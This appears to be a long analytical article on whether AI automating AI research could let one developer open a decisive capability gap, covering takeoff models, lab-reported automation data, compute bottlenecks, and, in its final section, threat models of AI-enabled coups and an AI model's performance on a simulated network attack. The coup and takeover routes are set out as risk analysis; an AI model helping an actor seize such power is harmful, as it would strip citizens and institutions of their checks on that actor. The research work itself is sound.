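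An acceleration might not cover every ability either. AI systems can improve most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing software or proving theorems. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in these narrow abilities, at least in the near term. A leader's models could then be far better than a rival's at programming but hardly better at running a business. The lead might still spread to other abilities if, for example, the AI systems discovered how to make models learn new tasks from very little data.

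### How fast and how far could progress go?

Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to quantify the software loop in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They modelled what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research, with compute held fixed. The result depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, how quickly the returns to further research decline, and how much software can improve before it reaches a limit.

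They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Their inputs are partly guesses, so these percentages are judgements, not measured frequencies. Both estimates are also conditional on the explosion happening, which is itself uncertain.

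A laboratory that made three years of progress in one year would be moving fast by any recent standard, but people would still have months to notice and respond. Ten years of progress in one year would be much harder to keep up with. For a competitor, though, the leader's pace matters less than whether and when the competitor can match it.

### How a few months can become a large gap

How much a lag matters depends on how capability grows. Let C(t) be the leader's capability at time t, and let the follower always reach the same level L months later. The follower's capability is then C(t − L), and the leader's advantage is the ratio:

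C(t) / C(t − L)

If capability grows exponentially at a rate g and the follower lags the leader by a time L, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant at e^(gL). For example, if capability doubles every 12 months and the lag is 4 months, the leader is always 1.26 times as capable as the follower.

When growth accelerates, a fixed lag gives a growing ratio. A simple example is capability that grows at a rate proportional to the level already reached, as output does in Davidson's model of a country outgrowing the world. It then follows the formula:

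C(t) = K / (T − t)

K is a constant, and T is the date at which the formula would give infinite capability. The follower is at K / (T − t + L), so dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives:

1 + L / (T − t)

The table shows the ratio for a lag of 4 months.

| Time left before T | Leader's capability divided by the follower's |
|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 2 |
| 0.4 months, or about 12 days | 11 |

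The follower is 4 months behind in every row, but those 4 months contain much more progress in the last row than in the first.

Real growth would have to depart from this formula before time T, when the formula reaches infinity. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* gives an earlier example, using rough estimates of world output over the past 2,000 years. The first doubling took about 1,000 years, the next 600 and the next 200. By 1975, output was doubling in 15 years, but the next doubling took 20. Growth can accelerate for centuries and then stop accelerating long before it approaches infinity.

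The frontier has recently advanced by about 15 points a year on the ECI, so a 4-month lag is worth about 5 points. If the leader progressed ten times as fast and the follower stayed 4 months behind, the gap would grow to about 50 points, more than the roughly 41 points between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). At three times the recent pace, which Davidson and Houlden consider much more likely than ten, the gap would be about 15 points, or about a year of recent progress.

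This is an illustration, not a forecast. The ECI would need much harder tests to measure such a lead, and nobody knows whether a point would still mean the same thing. The gap would also take time to open. In the tenfold case, it would grow by about 11 points a month and reach 50 after 4 months, when the follower would start to accelerate too.

The gap might then close again. If the leader's fast period lasted 6 months before it hit some limit, the follower would start its own fast period 4 months after the leader did. The gap would grow for 4 months, stay at 50 points for 2 and shrink back to 5 over the next 4. The leader would be further ahead than usual for ten months. To gain lasting power, it would have to use those months to secure something the follower could not later undo.

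### What if the follower speeds up at the same time?

The 50-point gap depends on the follower staying 4 calendar months behind. If the follower became ten times as fast on the same day as the leader, it would still need the same amount of research to match the leader's present model, so the gap would stay at 5 points. But the follower would do that research in 12 days instead of 4 months.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Daniel Kokotajlo compares AI projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. AI projects would behave like this if each kept all its discoveries to itself. If the leading project instead made only 10% of its new discoveries itself and got the other 90% from public research, that research would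 act like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader would still get slightly further ahead, but the time between the two would shrink dramatically.

The same assumption changes the ECI example a great deal. The table shows the position after the leader starts 5 points ahead and spends 4 months moving at ten times the usual pace.

| How much of the leader's extra progress the follower shares immediately | Gap after 4 months | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level at that point |
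|---|---|---|
| None | 50 points | 4 months, once it is also ten times as fast |
| 90% | 9.5 points | Less than a month |
| All of it | 5 points | 12 days |

Which row applies depends heavily on who can use the leader's best model. A developer that sells its new research model lets rivals use it for their own research. If the developer uses the model only internally and publishes none of the results, rivals have to build an equivalent themselves. They might still learn from leaks or from employees who change jobs. But if research became ten times as fast and people changed jobs no more often, the leader would have moved much further ahead by the time that knowledge reached rivals.

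Even with equal access to the model, a follower with too few chips could not keep up. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it could run only a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments. Its research might speed up on the same day as the leader's but by a smaller factor, so it would fall further behind in both research and time.

### Could one project leave everyone else behind?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated this in 2008, long before AI systems could help with AI research, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, expected a local takeoff, in which one project improves its AI so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Humans have accumulated better tools and knowledge but have never been able to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could improve the intelligence it uses to make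 improvements. Yudkowsky thought this feedback loop would either die out or accelerate explosively, because only a very specific rate of diminishing returns would keep progress steady.

The acceleration condition partly supports Yudkowsky. Progress is steady only if the product equals exactly one, a case Cunningham and colleagues call a "knife-edge". But if the product were slightly above or below one, the pace would change very slowly. For instance, if doubling efficiency multiplied the speed of improvement by 2.07, each doubling would take only about 3% less time than the last. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to doubt that the pace will stay constant, but it doesn't show that any change will be sudden.

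The economist Robin Hanson thought that progress usually comes from many small improvements made in many places. Projects trade with and copy each other, so one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined to pull far ahead. He also thought that an intelligent system would need a lot of accumulated knowledge, which one clever design would not replace. In one post, he praised Cyc, a project that had spent decades entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

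Developments since then give some support to both views. Today's models needed huge amounts of text and chips, and the leading developers use similar methods, much as Hanson would expect. But only a few companies can afford to train them, and the most valuable methods and model weights are no longer freely traded. Hanson's argument is weaker if a handful of laboratories produce most of the relevant innovation and keep it secret.

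Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that the change would be gradual. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, affecting economic growth and military strength almost as much as the better one. Others would therefore have powerful AI too by the time the better one arrived, so its owner would have a smaller advantage.

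Christiano's slow takeoff would still be extremely fast by historical standards. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. In the late 20th century, doubling took 15 to 20 years. He doubted that the world would look much as it does today until one project suddenly had overwhelming power.

Yudkowsky's best-known example against gradual change is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, so early versions of that ability had little chance to show up. He argued that AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model useful, so they would notice and exploit small improvements.

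In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano also argued that AI will take over AI research from people when it becomes slightly better at the work, so at first it should improve at roughly the pace people had reached. If it could already improve much faster than that, it would have taken over earlier. This makes a jump on the day of full automation less likely, but the pace could still rise quickly afterwards.

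Christiano's main argument is also more about the frontier as a whole than about who owns it. The slightly worse AI that comes first may belong to the same company as the better one, in which case the frontier could advance smoothly while other companies fell further behind. His conclusion that rivals stay close holds only if different actors own the slightly worse models, or at least have access to them.

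Kokotajlo accepted gradual progress for the sake of argument and asked whether one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. He assumed that AI would transform the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have conquered them during the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough with AI. Companies often have leads of this size already, and one AI company might find it easier to keep secrets for a few years than a whole country would for decades.

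He later withdrew the claim that a project would have a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead. He had confused being ahead in discoveries with being ahead in time. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, a leader needs ten times as many secret discoveries to stay 3 years ahead. Keeping a 3-year lead would then be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century, unless the leader produced a large share of the progress.

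This correction weakens the argument that one of many similar projects could suddenly take over, but weakens it less if research is already concentrated. Kokotajlo still thought that one company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gave no calculation for the 30%, so it is best read as an intuition.

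One commenter on the review suggested that technological progress might speed up much more than spying and leaks, since these depend on human relationships. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would help enough. Another commenter asked whether military superiority might depend on how many discoveries ahead a leader is, rather than how far ahead in time. If so, a lead that had shrunk from 4 months to 12 days could matter as much as before. Kokotajlo agreed this was possible and hoped someone could test it against historical data.

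Christiano and Kokotajlo came to disagree less. Christiano said it would not be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and become able to win a war easily, and that this could happen faster if progress accelerated. He did not expect the same of a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of the US government rather than fight it, using AI to make its lobbying and other forms of influence more effective.

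### How a gradual lead decides who accelerates first

A developer with a modest lead would probably automate its research before its rivals do. If its models are 4 months ahead when they become good enough to take over the work, its research starts to accelerate 4 months earlier. First place changes hands often, so the developer in front at that moment may have no structural advantage, but automation could extend a lead that would otherwise have been brief.

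An advantage in chips depends less on luck. A developer that has spent years investing its revenue in data centres can run more AI researchers from the first day and test more of their ideas. If experiments limit the acceleration, the compute each developer has built up also determines how far it gets before the acceleration stalls. A rival with fewer chips might discover the same way of automating research a week later and still benefit much less from it.

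Revenue can even help to start an acceleration. In a more detailed version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add economic loops, in which better models bring in money for more chips and data. Progress accelerates if the combined strength of the software and economic loops exceeds one. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 would slow down without help. A developer whose economic loops add 0.3 would reach 1.1 and accelerate, while one whose economic loops add only 0.1 would not. These numbers are invented, and the economic loops are slower because data centres take time to build. But the example shows how a developer that is good at turning better models into more compute could pass the threshold when a rival with an equally strong software loop cannot.

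A leader's earlier choices about access would also affect how much automated research widens the gap. In the two-rate model of the gradual route, automated research would raise a, the rate at which being ahead widens the gap. If followers could use the same models, it would also raise b, the rate at which they catch up. A developer that already used new models internally for months before release would have a stronger reason to continue, since a model that speeds up the developer's research may be worth more than the income from selling it.

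It is hard to predict which company's research would accelerate first, because the leading companies are so closely matched. If the loop became strong enough to cause an acceleration in the next few years, the first company would probably be American, as are the leading models and most of the world's AI compute. In that case, the US government could decide who else got to use the result.

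## Is AI speeding up AI research enough to open such a gap?

By mid-2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI was handing more of its research to AI systems. This probably made research faster, but the best available estimate is that AI's help was still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. That estimate is based on little data, and changing one of its inputs can reverse the result.

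### How much help would be enough?

Self-sustaining acceleration requires the product of three numbers to exceed one. Cunningham and colleagues had rough estimates for two of them, the return to research and the response of capability to efficiency. They used these to calculate how large the third, the response of research effort to capability, would have to be.

They estimated the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For efficiency, they used the estimate from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that it triples each year. Laboratories' staff and chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, where ln is the natural logarithm.

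For the response of capability to efficiency, they compared the ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. Ten times as much compute goes with a score about 15 points higher, or 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. They assumed that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute. The response of research effort to capability must then be more than:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

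For each ECI point gained to lead to another, a model that scores one point higher would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. The extra research would eventually make training about 15% more efficient, which is worth roughly one more point.

To see how close AI is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the ECI, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. If each of the 16 points helped equally, the gain per point was:

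ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

This is about 9%, so the product of the three numbers is 0.56. If a developer gained one ECI point by buying chips, the better model would eventually add 0.56 of a point through research, then another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. The loop would amplify progress but not keep accelerating it. To reach the threshold, the 16 points would have had to make staff about 12 times as productive.

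The fourfold figure is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, because staff were estimating their own productivity. The staff were also describing work with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the difference between two other models. Research also depends on more than staff. Suppose staff account for a third of research effort, in line with an older estimate of their share of model development costs. Making them four times as productive would then raise total research effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

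The first row of the table is Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, and each of the other rows changes one assumption to show how it affects the result.

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Staff account for a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
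| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |

The tenfold growth in the last row is not an extreme assumption, since it is Epoch AI's central estimate of overall algorithmic progress. But even with that growth, the product exceeds one only if AI makes staff about four times as productive. If AI makes them only twice as productive, the product falls to 0.59.

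The average of 9% could also hide a recent increase. As an invented example, suppose the first 12 points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last four raised this to 4 times. The gain would then be only about 3% per point at first but about 25% per point at the end, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

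They also give a way to estimate the gain without asking staff how productive they feel. If a developer divides its budget efficiently, the response of research effort to capability is:

ε(R,C) = γ × S

S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Work from 2023 implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold, a developer would have to spend more than half its research budget on running AI researchers even if γ is 0.3, and the whole budget would not be quite enough if γ is 0.15. The estimate of γ is old, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on S.

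OpenAI has published one clue about S. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but growth from 0.01% to 1% would have very different implications from growth from 0.1% to 10%. The figure also doesn't measure how much OpenAI discovered as a result of using AI assistance.

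### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for work that AI does on its own. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction for more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

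Anthropic derived these figures from internal records, including Slack messages. The figures show who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude instantly finished everything it led, and all other work took as long as before, research would be only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to check what Claude did.

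Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code was also for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as cleaning up old errors.

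The fourfold figure in the calibration comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues note that technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. That survey also relied on people's own estimates, but it wasn't limited to one AI company's staff.

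OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a system capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, according to The Information. The company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and measured the result itself.

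OpenAI's AI research intern still needs a lot of supervision, according to the company's own data. Of the tasks it completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The AI mostly wrote code, ran evaluations and fixed problems, and did little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had more compute by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI.

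OpenAI considers coding agents worth paying for. In mid-August, the median researcher there who used them spent more than $600 a day on them, and the top tenth spent over $7,000. At 230 working days a year, $600 a day comes to about $138,000 a year. If S in the formula above is rising, this kind of spending is the reason.

Outsiders cannot check most of these numbers. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Anthropic had not yet brought in outside evaluators when it published its index, but it planned to give them access to systems and data comparable to its employees' access, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

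| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity reported by Anthropic's research staff | 4 times | Anthropic |
| Productivity reported by technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |
| Share of research compute used to run coding models | 100-fold rise in six months | OpenAI |
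| Automated research intern | Goal reached in September 2026 | OpenAI |

### Which parts of research can AI do well?

AI has improved fastest at research tasks with a goal that a computer can check. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

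This does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast, because the starting code had much more room for improvement than a company's actual training code, which engineers have already worked on. METR's tests on NanoGPT, a small language model that contributors have tried to train as quickly as possible, are closer to a company's situation. AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements for longer, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for every 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come mainly from one run, so the point at which they stall is uncertain.

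Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly pick the fruit they can reach and then gain very little by searching further. If that holds for AI research in general, a developer with 30,000 agents might soon use up the easy improvements, and more agents would not help much until it had a better model.

Agents have also done well on a more open-ended problem. Anthropic asked Claude agents to find out how a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did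 not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

AI's ability to decide what to work on is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. The figure for Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, was 51%. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best evidence for acceleration. However, Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher had done badly. In another 127 cases, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

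So AI could greatly speed up optimisation and coding while people still had to choose the problems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit mathematically. In the model, better technology lets AI do more research per unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Research needs both the human tasks and the automated ones, so efficiency gains eventually achieve little unless the human share also falls. Anthropic's index is meant to track that share directly, which makes it more useful here than a count of lines of code.

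### Has AI progress itself accelerated?

If AI were making research several times as fast, models should be improving faster. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, without any obvious acceleration. With Cunningham and colleagues' inputs, a tripling of efficiency each year adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points, and growth in compute accounts for most of the other 7. If research had become four times as fast overall, better methods alone would have added about 28 points a year.

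This is good evidence that a fourfold gain in staff productivity has not made research as a whole four times as fast. It is weaker evidence about the latest models, because Claude began leading a substantial share of Anthropic's research only after February 2026, and a developer needs months to turn new methods into a released model. Discoveries also tend to become harder over time, so AI could be making a real contribution just by keeping the pace from falling.

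*Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Mythos Preview, disputes that progress is steady. Using Anthropic's own ECI measurements, it argues that the company made about half a year's normal progress in two months. But Anthropic had been behind the leader on the ECI, so part of the jump was catching up, and Fable 5 later took first place by only one point.

Software tasks provide the best evidence of faster progress. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete half of the time, based on how long they would take a person. Anthropic reports that this length has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks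 a year after that.

In these examples, however, the fastest growth came in the first year. Going from 4 to 90 minutes takes about four and a half doublings, and going from 90 minutes to 12 hours takes three. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, but a self-sustaining acceleration should shorten the doubling time as AI takes over more of the research. METR could not measure Mythos Preview precisely enough to tell whether this had started, because it found that the model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tests can measure.

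There is even less evidence of a broad acceleration outside research and software. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 business executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Businesses often adopt new technology slowly, so the survey is better evidence about AI's economic effects than about what the models can do. But an actor would need those effects to turn better AI into economic power.

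### Would a shortage of chips stop the acceleration?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how each company's ratio of compute to staff changed as wages and the price of compute changed. Their basic equation is:

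ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, p is the price of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If σ is above one, the company can replace compute with researchers fairly easily, but if it is below one, each is of little use without the other, and adding researchers alone eventually stops helping.

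Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for compute, at 2.58. That would mean a large AI workforce could make up for scarce compute. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest models, so that each experiment takes more compute as models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

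A hypothetical example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, the largest models take 100 times as much compute to train, and a laboratory responds by spending more of its budget on compute. If the total amount of compute is what matters, the laboratory has bought more of something that became cheaper, so compute and staff look like substitutes. But an experiment at the scale of the largest models now costs ten times as much. If those experiments are what matter, the laboratory is spending more on something that became more expensive, which suggests that staff cannot replace them.

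Suppose that compute and staff count equally, and a laboratory makes its research workforce 100 times as large without adding any chips. Research effort would grow about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, just under double if σ is 0.5, and not grow at all if σ is zero.

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They had better data for the first, but if it were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed the result. Both versions assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, because they had only OpenAI's ratio for 2024. The later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments that year would make the ratio nine to one, though the two figures may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second result.

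AI could also get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a laboratory can predict how a method will work in a full-sized model from a test that uses a thousandth of the compute, it can run a thousand small tests with the compute of one full-sized test. An AI that was better than people at such predictions would let the laboratory learn more from the chips it already has.

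*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to doubt that small tests would be enough. Its revised version estimates that new methods made frontier-scale training 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but made training with about a millionth of that compute only about 20 times as efficient. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more in larger training runs, so a laboratory that tested them only on a small scale could have underestimated them.

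These estimates are extrapolations, since the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had fitted statistical models to data on published systems and found no sign of a large effect of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues favor the newer experiments, and report that these imply efficiency gains of 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and 1.5 times at small scale. Replacing the yearly tripling in the calibration with these figures lowers the product from 0.56 to 0.47 with the frontier-scale gain, or to 0.21 with the small-scale gain.

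Data could be another bottleneck. Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better training data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, filtering the text used in the first stage of training seems to give only a one-time boost. Data for the later stages looks more promising, because AI systems could help design the practice tasks that models learn from.

### What do forecasters expect?

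Forecasts of an acceleration are hard to compare because they define it differently. In METR's August 2025 pilot study, participants estimated the chance that effective compute, which combines chips with better methods, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Even a threefold acceleration might come from a single large improvement and would not have to sustain itself.

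In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. He was forecasting full automation, which would not necessarily lead to self-sustaining acceleration. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for more advanced AI research, and it has a commercial interest in sounding confident about that target.

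Anthropic thinks AI will most likely do much of the research while people still choose its direction and judge the results. It expects this to make progress compound, but also describes a future in which limits on chips, energy or the models' judgement stall the trend. CSET thinks it may be hard to detect an extreme intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance. If so, the probabilities above are informed opinions, and the lack of an acceleration so far is only somewhat reassuring.

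### Could the help so far put one developer far ahead?

Even without a self-sustaining acceleration, a developer could pull ahead if it got more help from AI than its rivals did. Suppose, using the inputs above, that AI makes one developer's research 1.6 times as fast and doesn't help its rival. Better methods normally add about 7 ECI points a year, so the developer would gain about 4 extra points in a year, equal to three or four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. If the true speed-up were fourfold, it would gain about 21 extra points, or a year and a half of progress.

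The leading developers all have AI coding tools, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell theirs. A company gains an advantage mainly in the months when it uses a new model that nobody else has. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about three months before a model of its class went on general sale. If the model made research 1.6 times as fast, a three-month head start would gain a company about one ECI point, too little to distinguish from measurement error. If it made research four times as fast, the gain would be about five points, roughly equal to a normal four-month lead. Both figures are probably too high for 2026, since rivals had other models to help them in the meantime. They would be too low if a developer kept a much better research model to itself for a year.

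## How would a capability gap become power over others?

A developer that kept a much better model to itself for a year would have faster research and better advice than its rivals, but these alone would not give it power over them. To gain that power, an actor has to run the better system, use it to build a large advantage in some activity, such as hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and then prevail over people who resist.

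| Step | What it takes besides the model | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Run a better system | Chips for many copies, money, and enough secrecy to stop others from copying it | Days, once the chips are in place |
| Gain a large advantage in an activity | A way to reach the networks, voters or factories involved | Hours for one break-in, months for a political campaign, years for new weapons |
| Prevail over resistance | Soldiers, officials and workers who cooperate, or machines that replace them, and usually some claim to legal authority | Days for a military coup, often years for an elected leader who removes the checks on his power |

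The times are rough judgements, because nobody has taken all three steps with AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the whole chain. Suppose a better model has a 50% chance of giving its owner a large advantage in hacking, and that advantage has a 10% chance of giving the owner control of a government. The chance of both is 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why impressive test results alone cannot settle whether a capability gap would become power. Strong results on a hacking test could raise the first estimate without providing any evidence about the second.

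### The exclusive-access argument

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. It focuses on future systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. The danger it describes comes from a few people having such systems when nobody else does. If everyone had them, people could use them to keep each other in check.

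They expect this partly because fewer AI projects will be able to compete. Training costs are rising, automated research could put one project far ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects to keep their work secure. The remaining projects would probably never release their most dangerous abilities and would release the others late. A delay of a few months would matter much more once progress had accelerated.

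Access could also narrow within an AI project. When Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote, many employees of AI companies could use new models with few safeguards, and the public got a more restricted version some months later. They expect companies to limit their employees' access as models become more dangerous. But a chief executive could demand unmonitored use to raise productivity, and a head of state could demand it for national security. Researchers currently need the best models to do their jobs. If AI took over those jobs, only a few senior leaders might still have access, and they could hide how capable their systems were.

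Three companies with equally capable models could keep each other in check, but their competition would not help employees at any one company restrain its chief executive. So far, access within the leading companies seems fairly broad. At Anthropic, for example, many research staff used Mythos Preview before the company announced it.

Compute determines how much a person could do with exclusive access to an AI model. Forethought estimates that by 2030, an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Someone with the same model and a thousandth of the chips could run 1 to 10 million. Nobody knows whether AI will become that efficient, and the estimate doesn't cover whether there would be enough useful work for all the copies.

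Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways to turn this workforce into control of a country. Its owner could take over armed forces that the state had already automated, build new ones in secret, or use superior advice and persuasion to win an ordinary political struggle. The first two depend on robots that can replace soldiers or factory workers. The political route needs the least new technology, but it leaves the most people able to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say AI would need to be far more capable than it was in 2025 for any of this to notably raise the risk of a coup.

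### Why other people's cooperation matters

A coup can succeed even if most of the army doesn't support it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they try to join the side they expect to win. The plotters seize a few important buildings, announce that the army supports them and hope that nobody contradicts them. Officers who believe that the others have accepted the new regime have a reason to accept it too, even if they preferred the old one.

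This makes existing governments less secure than the size of their armies suggests, but also gives people a way to resist. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that eventually returned power to a more democratic government because many parts of society were dissatisfied and the country could not function without them. In a mature democracy, soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution, which makes a coup very hard to start.

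An actor with much better AI could weaken this check by persuading people that resistance is hopeless or by replacing those who might refuse. Persuasion doesn't require robots, but it can fail if one respected general publicly refuses to go along. Replacement is more reliable but much harder. Davidson thinks a plotter who controlled 10% of an automated army could succeed if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In that case, how the automated army was designed would matter more than who had the best model at the time.

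### How much power does a lead in hacking give?

The best evidence is on hacking, because Britain's AISI gives new models the same tests. Before April 2026, no model had completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview then completed it in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

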